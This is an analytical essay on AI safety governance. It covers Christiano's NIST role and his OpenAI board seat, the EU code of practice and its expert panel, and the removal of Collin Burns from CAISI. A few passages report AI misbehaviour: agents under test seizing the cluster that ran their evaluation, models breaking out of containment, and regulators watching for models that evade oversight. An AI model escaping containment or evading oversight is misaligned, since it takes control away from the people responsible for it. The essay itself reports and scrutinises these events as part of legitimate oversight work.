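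The objections concerned both the hiring process and Christiano's views. One source said that the department had rushed him through hiring and that nobody had known until that day. Raimondo reportedly chose him herself. Staff also feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism, which prioritizes humanity's long-term future, would compromise the institute's objectivity.

VentureBeat asked Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano for comment but had received no reply when it published. The Daily Beast soon wrote of a "mutiny brewing" in an opinion piece that repeated VentureBeat's report and added no source of its own. No public account appears to identify anyone who resigned over the appointment. Some people at NIST were probably angry, but two unnamed sources are not enough to establish how widespread the anger was.

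Kaushik defended the choice, pointing out that the executive order had asked the institute to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" for this, though Christiano is a computer scientist whose expertise was in testing models, not in weapons. Kaushik is also not fully independent, because his employer has taken grants from Horizon. But he understood why NIST's scientists were apprehensive, and he said that Raimondo should reconsider if the agency was going to lose its "superstar scientists" over one appointment.

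Raimondo went ahead with the appointment in April, making Christiano head of AI safety. In the Department of Commerce's announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, she argued that the institute needed the country's top talent and described her five new appointees as "the best in their fields". Christiano would design and run tests of the most advanced models, mainly for abilities that concern national security, and advise on how to reduce the risks. The department cited his work on human feedback, ARC and outside testing as his credentials. It did not respond to the complaints about how it had hired him.

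The other four came from different traditions:

- Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, was an anthropologist who had run research programmes for DARPA and IARPA.
- Mara Quintero Campbell, the acting chief operating officer, was a lawyer who had managed operations for 300 staff elsewhere in the department.
- Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, would bring in the views of civil society groups.
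- Mark Latonero, who would lead international work, had studied the social effects of technology and helped with both the executive order and NIST's earlier guidance on AI risk.

Reich and Latonero were well placed to object if the institute neglected harms such as bias. But Christiano held the job in which technical judgement mattered most, so their presence in the leadership could not fully resolve concerns about his beliefs.

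### Beliefs, past employers and hiring

Critics often treat three separate complaints about Christiano as one: that his beliefs made him biased, that his years at OpenAI gave him a conflict of interest, and that the department hired him irregularly. Each requires different evidence, and any one could be right while the others are wrong. Senator Cruz also named Christiano in his letters.

Complaints that Christiano is biased usually cite an estimate he gave of AI risk. The Daily Beast wrote that he saw the odds of AI eradicating humanity as a coin flip. The "50/50" remark came from a 2023 podcast, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). His later figures depend heavily on what he is estimating. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a lecture published by Christiano and Wiblin (2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers built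 AI in the fastest and easiest way they could. He hoped they would do better. Two months earlier, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) had put the overall risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He calls these figures subjective beliefs that do not come from a model.

Even the lower figures are alarming, and many AI researchers would dispute them. But a tester who thought the danger negligible would also bring a prior belief to the work. The executive order had told the institute to look at weapons risks, so Christiano's beliefs do not explain that focus, but they could have affected how he read ambiguous results. To check, it would help to know whether he set the pass marks before running a test, whether his tests ever produced reassuring results, and whether the British institute found the same things in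 the same models. Neglect of the institute's other duties would also count against him.

Christiano had left OpenAI about three years before he joined NIST. In replies to questions under the LessWrong copy of his statement, *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board*, he wrote that he had held no OpenAI equity when he joined NIST and held none in September 2026. If so, he lacked the most obvious financial motive to protect the company. This is his own account, given more than two years after the appointment, and a financial disclosure from 2024 would be stronger evidence.

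He also confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which he had not discussed publicly before. Another commenter described it as a promise not to disparage the company and a lifelong promise not to interfere with its relations with staff, suppliers or investors. Christiano disagreed with the legal and practical analysis behind that description. Still, such a promise matters more than an old salary for an official whose work might expose faults in OpenAI's models. It would help to know whether NIST had seen the agreement, whether OpenAI could still enforce it, and whether he judged OpenAI's models more gently than its competitors'.

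Christiano's ties to nonprofits have received less attention but may matter as much. The institute planned to pay for outside safety research, and he had founded ARC and the testing project that moved to METR, both of which did work the institute might want to buy. Records of its grants, its contracts and his recusals would show whether this caused a problem. The House committee's letter was about this kind of risk, in which people in a small field judge and fund each other's work.

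The complaint about hiring should be the easiest to settle, because the job notice, the names of any other candidates and the date of the offer would probably decide it. Similar documents about Buchanan have come out, but nobody appears to have published Christiano's. VentureBeat described the post as non-political, which would normally mean that the agency fills it through open competition or under direct-hire authority, a faster route for scarce skills. If Raimondo chose Christiano first and officials then looked for a procedure to justify the choice, NIST's staff had a fair grievance even if he was the best person for the job. Speed alone would not be irregular, and Kaushik argued that the order's "aggressive timelines" required it and that a quick hire should be celebrated.

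### Two years in office

According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who introduced his lectures, Christiano was head of safety from 2024 to 2026, so he outlasted the administration that appointed him. In June 2025 Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has since become CAISSI, the name used in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The new leadership had removed "safety" from the title and had no obligation to Raimondo, but it kept her most controversial appointee, which is decent evidence that he was useful, or at least hard to replace.

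During this period, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. According to NIST, its work also included draft guidance to help developers evaluate and reduce risks, and an international network of safety institutes. None of these accounts credits Christiano personally or indicates whether he took part in the agreement with OpenAI, his former employer.

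Christiano also published little while in government. Wiblin, who admires his work and has followed it for over a decade, says this is his only frustration with him. A commenter on LessWrong thought Christiano had "traded away his voice" for influence inside government. That may have been worthwhile, since a tester with access to unreleased models can learn things that an essayist cannot. But outsiders have little evidence for judging his influence or his fairness.

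### A seat on OpenAI's safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced in September 2026 that Christiano was joining its board and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI. A commenter on LessWrong quoted a memorandum with California's attorney general under which the committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

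Christiano still holds a government post while he sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. Axios' early report, *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), wrongly put him on the company's board as well and referred to his government post in the past tense. According to the foundation, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board and is still a senior technical adviser at CAISI. Wiblin also described him as a government adviser that November, though his main job is now leading ARC.

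The foundation says he will deal with the conflict by recusing himself from all OpenAI-related matters and from all model evaluations. The second recusal matters because a damaging report on a competitor's model could help OpenAI, but it also means the government can no longer use him for the work it hired him to do. The announcement leaves unclear whether a standard that binds every developer counts as an OpenAI-related matter. The Commerce Department could clear this up by publishing his terms, as Britain did with Hogarth's.

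A seat on an oversight committee is different from a job building or selling models. Christiano wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He was joining because he thought the company could reduce that risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. Critics of the revolving door can reply that officials may treat a company leniently in the hope of any later position there, including a prestigious seat with no equity. Nothing public suggests that Christiano did so, but the tests that might show it are mostly not public.

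Some of the harshest criticism came from inside the AI safety community. One commenter, who shares many of Christiano's fears about AI and had also been affiliated with OpenAI, wrote that AI companies had "heavily captured" the field. The commenter had resigned from Constellation, a group of AI safety researchers where they considered Christiano the biggest influence on strategy. They argued that by joining the board, he was in effect committing himself not to discuss the companies honestly, which is a charge of cultural capture.

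His lectures that November are some evidence against it. Speaking for himself, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and suggested that developers should probably slow down now. He also discussed an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster running their evaluation, and compared how it unfolded to a takeover attempt. A director who had agreed to protect OpenAI's reputation would be unlikely to have picked that example, though criticizing a known failure is easier for him than voting to hold back a profitable model would be.

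## Outside experts advising the European Commission

The British and US governments hired specialists such as Irving and Christiano to test models. The European Union relies more on outside experts who keep their jobs elsewhere. Thirteen of them drafted the code of practice that AI developers can follow to comply with EU law, and another 60 now advise the officials who enforce that law. Several have links to the organizations in the American and British cases. But AI companies opposed parts of the code during drafting, and the best-documented outside influence on it came from company lobbyists.

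### Staff, drafters and advisers

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Companies whose models pose a "systemic risk", meaning possible harm on a very large scale, have heavier duties. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these rules and draws on three groups of specialists.

| | AI Office technical staff | Chairs and vice-chairs of the code | Scientific panel |
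|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Commission recruitment, normally of EU citizens | Open call; the AI Office chose 13 | Open call; the Commission chose 60 |
| Pay | EU salary scale | None mentioned in the announcement | Only for tasks the AI Office requests, plus travel |
| Term | Mostly fixed-term contracts | September 2024 to July 2025 | Two years, renewable |
| Independence | EU staff rules | A criterion for selection | No job or compromising contract with an AI provider; public declarations |
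| Powers | Investigate companies for the Commission | Draft a voluntary code | Advise, ask for information, issue alerts |

The AI Office began advertising for technology specialists in early 2024. It hires them mainly as contract agents, temporary EU employees on a published pay scale, so no donor pays their salaries. EU staff rules require employees to report conflicts of interest and let the institution restrict some jobs that former staff take within two years of leaving. The rule that staff must be EU nationals makes hiring harder because so many specialists in the field are American, British or Canadian, and it is one reason to use outside advisers.

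The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had also "quietly hired" several outside specialists to help regulators spot signs that models might evade human oversight. One was METR, the evaluator that took over Christiano's testing project.

The Talos Network runs the nearest European equivalent to Horizon's fellowship. It trains people for careers in European AI policy and places some of them at think tanks for a few months. The programme grew out of Training for Good, a charity with roots in effective altruism, so Horizon's critics could ask the same questions about whom Talos selects. But Talos fellows who want to work at the AI Office must go through the Commission's own recruitment, and the Commission pays their salaries.

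### The thirteen drafters

*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) explains that the code is meant to help companies comply with the Act while other bodies write technical standards. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can demonstrate compliance by following the code. The European Commission says this involves less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than other methods. The drafters therefore had more influence than the code's voluntary status suggests.

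Experts had until 25 August 2024 to apply, according to Euronews (2024). On 30 September, the European Commission (2024) announced the 13 people it had chosen and said it had looked for expertise, independence, and a balance of countries and genders. These experts led four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, risk mitigation, and companies' internal governance. They had to turn comments from nearly 1,000 participants into successive drafts. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then decided whether the result was adequate.

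| Name | Role | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Markus Anderljung | Vice-chair, governance | GovAI; earlier on loan to the UK Cabinet Office |
| Daniel Privitera | Vice-chair, risk mitigation | Founder of the KIRA Center, an AI policy nonprofit in Berlin |
| Alexander Zacherl | Vice-chair, risk assessment | Helped build the UK AI Safety Institute's technical team; earlier at DeepMind |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Vice-chair, risk mitigation | Doctoral student at Cambridge; co-founded the UK institute as a ministerial adviser |
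| Yoshua Bengio | Chair, risk mitigation | Computer scientist at the Université de Montréal |
| Matthias Samwald | Chair, risk assessment | AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna |
| Marta Ziosi | Vice-chair, risk assessment | Oxford researcher on AI standards; earlier on algorithmic bias |
| Anka Reuel | Vice-chair, governance | Doctoral student in technical AI governance at Stanford |
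| Marietje Schaake | Chair, governance | Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament |
| Nuria Oliver | Co-chair, transparency | Director of an AI research foundation in Alicante |
| Rishi Bommasani | Vice-chair, transparency | Stanford researcher on the social impact of AI |
| Alexander Peukert | Co-chair, copyright | Law professor in Frankfurt |
| Céline Castets-Renard | Vice-chair, copyright | Law professor in Ottawa |

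Two of the 13 came from nonprofits that work on AI safety or governance, and three had worked for the British government. Anderljung belongs to both groups. Of the other nine, eight were academics and Schaake was a former politician.

These totals understate the role of AI safety specialists, because Bengio had also turned much of his attention to severe risks. Counting him, specialists held at least five of the nine posts in the three groups on safety, and none of the four on transparency and copyright. Some of the specialists already knew one another well. Privitera was lead writer of an international report on AI safety that Bengio chaired, and the two then led the same working group. Anderljung was the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper on licensing that Jade Leung co-wrote.

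### From six risks to four

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks: cyber-attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The final text of July 2025 required companies to examine four, and no longer listed discrimination and automated AI research as separate risks.

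*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory with the German group LobbyControl, reports that the code's treatment of discrimination changed in two steps. The second draft, in December 2024, split the risks into a mandatory list and a weaker one for "additional" consideration. Google and Microsoft then used identical wording in confidential papers to member states to argue that large-scale illegal discrimination belonged on the weaker list. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* moved it there in March 2025. Under that draft, companies had to examine risks on the weaker list only if those risks were reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

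The papers are good evidence that two companies asked for this change and got it, but weaker evidence that the drafters agreed because the companies had asked. There was also a legal argument for the change, since the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can discriminate too. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, so the Act did not require the drafters to take discrimination off the mandatory list.

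Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organization, objected that the new test let companies decide for themselves what was foreseeable. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission to express their "great concern". Reporters Without Borders left the process.

Their complaint resembles Deborah Raji's fear that talk of extinction will crowd out rules on bias and privacy. The third draft partly fits that fear, because it downgraded discrimination as a risk and, according to the European Commission, had 16 commitments on safety and security and two on transparency and copyright. But the documented pressure came from Google and Microsoft. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, joined the rights groups in complaining that the Commission was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech". The safety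 specialists among the drafters may still have given ground on discrimination more readily than they would have on loss of control, but no public record of their discussions shows whether they did.

Companies pushed hardest on copyright. The third draft replaced a ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and threatened not to sign, and the US government sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. Meta still refused to sign the final version. The AI industry would have had little reason to fight the drafters this hard if their ties to the AI safety community had made them serve the industry's interests.

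### Who could speak to the drafters

The reported invitation list for private workshops with the chairs named 15 companies, nearly half of them American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. About 350 other organizations, including rights groups, publishers and universities, had no access to these workshops. In their own meetings, they had to submit questions beforehand on a polling platform and could not unmute themselves. The AI Office had promised all participants the minutes of the company workshops, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said it never sent them. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

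Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and told Euronews that everyone had an equal chance to take part through "the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This contradicts the Commission's own plans, which gave model developers workshops that nobody else could attend. The Commission had offered a better defence when it held the first workshop, saying that the drafters needed to discuss the code's content directly with these companies because it mainly binds them. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all. Google, by contrast, complained that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers.

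A need for technical discussion does not explain why the minutes stayed private or why the rights groups' workshop came so late. The imbalance also seems to have continued to the end. In June 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) said that the Commission had again given a few leading American companies privileged access as drafting neared its end.

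The campaigners also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office during the drafting. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the campaigners were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Wavestone, the lead contractor, had helped French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award while it worked on the code. Intellera, the second contractor, belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services. Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of the third contractor, the Centre for European Policy Studies.

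According to insiders, the consultants organized meetings and summarized written comments for the drafting, so they could affect which arguments the chairs noticed. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, said such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, and no evidence has emerged that the consultants slanted a summary. Still, they had current commercial ties to companies the code would cover, whereas critics of AI safety specialists usually have to point to former jobs or a donor's investments.

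### The scientific panel

The panel's members face stricter published rules than the drafters did. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) bars them from working for an AI provider during their term, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. The European Commission (2025) required applicants to declare any interest that could reasonably seem to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and said it would publish the declarations of those it selected. The disclosures of American special government employees, who do comparable work, are usually confidential.

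The rules do not require members to sell shares, as Britain required of Hogarth, or set a cooling-off period after they leave. The ban on contracts applies to the expert personally, and the regulation does not specify when an employer's contract should disqualify a member, though the declaration should at least reveal such a contract. For example, Marius Hobbhahn, a member, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI.

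Applications were open from 16 June to 14 September 2025, and the Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and no country may have more than three. The European Commission lists 60 members, of whom 11 come from elsewhere, one fewer than the maximum.

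Most members work in academia, but the AI safety community is well represented. Members include Hobbhahn, Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and two former OpenAI staff members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton. According to the University of Cambridge, five members, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, have past or present ties to the same Cambridge research centre. Four members (Anderljung, Bengio, Castets-Renard and Samwald) helped draft the code. Their knowledge of what the code was meant to achieve is useful, but they may be slow to see its failures.

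The panel's main formal power is the "qualified alert", a warning about a particular model:

1. Members may start preparing an alert on their own initiative. They need reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets them if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.
2. A majority of the panel must approve the alert. With 60 members, that means 31 votes.
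3. The panel sends the alert through a secure channel with its reasons, the relevant facts and the provider's contact details.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only once the panel has supplied it.
5. The office either closes the alert or takes it further by requesting documents, evaluating the model or asking the company to act. Before doing so, it must inform the AI Board.
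6. If the office goes ahead, the panel's secretariat appoints three members to advise on the measures.

An alert can also lead the Commission to classify the model as a systemic risk, which obliges its provider to reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. But the panel can force only a decision on an alert, not its outcome, and the regulation does not require the AI Office to explain why it has closed one. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a company, and the office must give reasons if it refuses. Such a request needs the support of a third of the panel's members and must serve a task the panel is already working on.

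The pay rules could also discourage alerts. Members receive fees only for tasks the AI Office requests, so they are not paid for alerts they prepare on their own initiative.

The panel's rules do not automatically apply to everyone who advises the Commission. Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* quotes a campaigner as saying that the Commission's envoy for industrial AI owns millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies. The Ombudsman has opened an inquiry into the envoy's appointment.

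### First work in late 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests covered safety, security and outside testing, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The first enforcement effort therefore addressed copyright holders' concerns as well as safety, even if copyright holders had lost ground in the drafting.

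On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which AI companies had lost control of their models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked both companies to report every case in which a model had broken out of containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result.

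The Commission has not said which questions came from the panel, or announced any qualified alert. But the panel, many of whose members come from the AI safety community, has helped a regulator question the two companies that critics most often accuse that community of serving. At its meeting on 23 November, the panel began planning work on evaluations and on the four risks in the final code. It put "socio-technical risks" under the same heading as manipulation, which may put discrimination back on the agenda. The rights groups can also reach the Commission through the Advisory Forum, a separate, broader body on which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights has a permanent role, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

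## The removal of Collin Burns in 2026

Experts on the EU's scientific panel may have worked for AI companies before their term, but may not do so during it. The White House treated Collin Burns more strictly. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. He was removed within days, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic. It is reasonable to object to a company's recent employee running the office that tests its models. But the administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic at the time, no published account mentions a conflict-of-interest review, and the office has since become less independent.

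### From safety to standards

The institute's troubles began well before Burns arrived. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and its staff did not go to that month's AI summit in Paris. Axios then reported that NIST, the parent agency, was preparing to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of its semiconductor programme, and that the cuts would leave the safety institute "gutted". In the first round, in early March, NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, according to Axios (2025). Of these, 42 worked in the semiconductor offices and none were technical staff. NIST lost many more people later in the year, but Paul Christiano, the institute's head of AI safety, stayed.

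Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and gave it a new purpose that June. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare American models with foreign ones, look for backdoors in adversaries' systems, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

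FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the office's main role as "more or less the same". That was fair with regard to testing, but the duty to resist foreign regulation was a different kind of work, because an office that measures the dangers of American models also had to help argue against other countries' rules for those models.

### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

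In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that public distrust of AI was the product of a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt attributes much of their funding to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She describes Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest donor.

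Open Philanthropy replied that much of its work supports scientific and technological progress. It said that AI had enormous potential but also posed "unprecedented risks", that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view, and that it funded "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage those risks.

Sacks was right that a few donors pay for a large part of this field, and the reply does not dispute it. His claim that donors created public distrust of AI is much weaker. He cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many ways that the gap is little evidence of the effect of donations. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes in support of effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. If donors had created the distrust, people would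 be more likely to repeat the donors' fears about extinction.

Sacks and Senator Cruz objected to the same funder for different reasons. Cruz thought the network was helping large AI companies write rules that suited them, while Sacks thought it was turning the public against AI. Sacks moved closer to Cruz's view in July 2026, when he called OpenAI and Anthropic a "duopoly" that wanted to eliminate open-source competition, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

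### Four days in April

Sacks had left his White House post by the time the Commerce Department picked Burns, and no published account appears to connect him with the removal. There are two main accounts of it. Ian Duncan of the Washington Post based his on people who described private conversations on condition of anonymity, and Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes it at length. The other, Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), appeared in the conservative Daily Signal.

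| | Washington Post | Daily Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Had Burns started? | Yes, on Monday 20 April | He was still "in the onboarding process" |
| Who acted? | The White House, on Thursday 23 April | The Commerce Department |
| Why? | Officials were concerned about his work at Anthropic | The department wanted to go in a different direction |
| Who replaced him? | Chris Fall | Chris Fall |

In both accounts, the Commerce Department first chose Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, and Fall was the new choice before the week was over. The accounts may not conflict about whether Burns had started, since new employees are often still completing their paperwork after four days. According to a note on Mitchell's article, an earlier version said Burns "would leave CAISI", which would make little sense if he had never joined.

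The main disagreement is over who made the decision, and the Post's version has more support. A June Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, also said that the White House had abruptly asked Burns to resign. Some officials told the Journal they thought the feud with Anthropic was the reason. The Daily Signal's version came partly from a Commerce Department official, and the department had an obvious reason not to publicize that the White House had overruled it.

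Hostility to Anthropic may not have been the only reason for Burns's removal. One of the Post's sources said that some senior White House figures had not heard about the choice in advance. They may have objected to Commerce filling a sensitive post without them, whoever the candidate was. The Information later reported that Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI at about this time. This would fit a struggle over control of the office, though it does not explain why Burns in particular was removed.

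Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the same administration, wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job. He said the White House had "bumped" Burns over his association with the company, and called the decision "a dumb but predictable own goal". Ball's criticism is hard to dismiss as partisan, but he did not say how he knew the reason for the removal.

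### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. According to Straight Arrow News, it would not loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and the Pentagon effectively blacklisted it in February 2026. The White House was trying to calm the dispute when, in early March, The Information obtained a memo by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, reports that Amodei attacked OpenAI in the memo and called Trump a petty dictator. Amodei apologized the next day, but the memo had encouraged officials to carry out their threat to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had made the designation by April.

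Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, made the fullest argument against Anthropic. He said its models might carry a "policy bias" from the company's constitution (its written principles for the models), culture and people, and he did not want defence contractors designing weapons with them. This resembles the complaint about cultural capture, except that Michael was worried about software as well as staff. Anyone who accepted his argument would also have had doubts about a government tester who had just left Anthropic. Michael does not appear to have commented publicly on Burns.

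The government's position was inconsistent. In the same weeks, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had released to only about 40 organizations. CAISI was also assessing the risks of Mythos. Burns would therefore have overseen tests of his former employer's most powerful model while the government was both depending on the company and punishing it.

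### Three months under Chris Fall

Fall was a more conventional choice. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had earlier worked at the Office of Naval Research, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, but nothing in published accounts of his career suggests that he had tested AI models.

In early May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, and Fall said they would help it "scale our work in the public interest", as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. The White House then told CAISI to take the announcement down while officials finished an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. After Trump signed it in June, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing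 its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. According to the Journal's report, some other officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave work CAISI was already doing to a new group.

OpenAI lobbied the government to give CAISI more money and responsibility. Critics of AI companies could read this as evidence that CAISI was too friendly to the companies. But the companies also had a practical reason to prefer CAISI to the security agencies, which might delay a release they considered dangerous. Sacks disliked strict testing by either CAISI or the security agencies and warned that it could slow deployment.

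CAISI's limited influence became clear on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Fall's office seems to have tested one of the models days earlier, but that its findings had little effect on the decision. Senior officials, business leaders and Sacks, who was no longer the president's AI adviser, competed to influence the outcome. Transformer belongs to the network whose influence is in dispute, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. However, its account is consistent with what happened in July, when the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws, and did not name CAISI among the participants.

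Fall resigned on 20 July. The administration gave no reason. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary, although in April the department had introduced him simply as the "next Director". Arvind Raman became acting director. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, according to NIST (2026), and had become NIST's director three weeks earlier. The department expected to announce a permanent successor to Fall "in the coming weeks". As of early December, it does not appear to have named one.

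### A new name and a line to the White House

CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* points out that this could cause confusion, because researchers use the phrase for a system better than people at every mental task. The office's official description barely changed. In NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is still industry's "primary point of contact" in government, but now for "commercial SI systems".

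In October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information. They would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The following month, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026).

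Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could now alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Supporters said that being close to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and money. Both could happen. CAISSI had good tests but little influence over the June decision on Anthropic, and access to the people who make such decisions would help it gain influence. But an informal line to the White House leaves no clear record of who asked for a change to a report, so outsiders would struggle to tell advice from interference.

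CAISI has stopped publishing its own results, which makes this even harder. It still tells others how to test models, so the Associated Press slightly overstated the halt when it wrote that the office had "stopped publishing its research". NIST has since released draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task, and is taking comments until February 2027.

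Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked for the evaluations in June. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models, which had found security weaknesses in the Chinese ones. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, not to Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI. He evidently thought the decision lay with the White House more than three months before the planned staff move became public.

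In November the administration also declined to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents about its voluntary framework for testing AI models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The administration had agreed in September to produce documents after a lawsuit under freedom of information law.

### Ten million dollars

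CAISI receives $10 million a year from Congress. Its British counterpart receives £66 million (about $89 million), nearly nine times as much. Transformer puts the ratio at almost six because it also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which is spread over two years and raises CAISI's 2026 funding to about $15 million. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff.

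The difference in funding may show in the results. OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. This is suggestive, but companies choose what they report, and CAISSI may have passed on findings that were not published. Leadership and staffing may also explain the gap. Britain's institute kept the same chair from 2023 and employed former OpenAI and DeepMind staff in senior roles, while the American office had two directors in three months.

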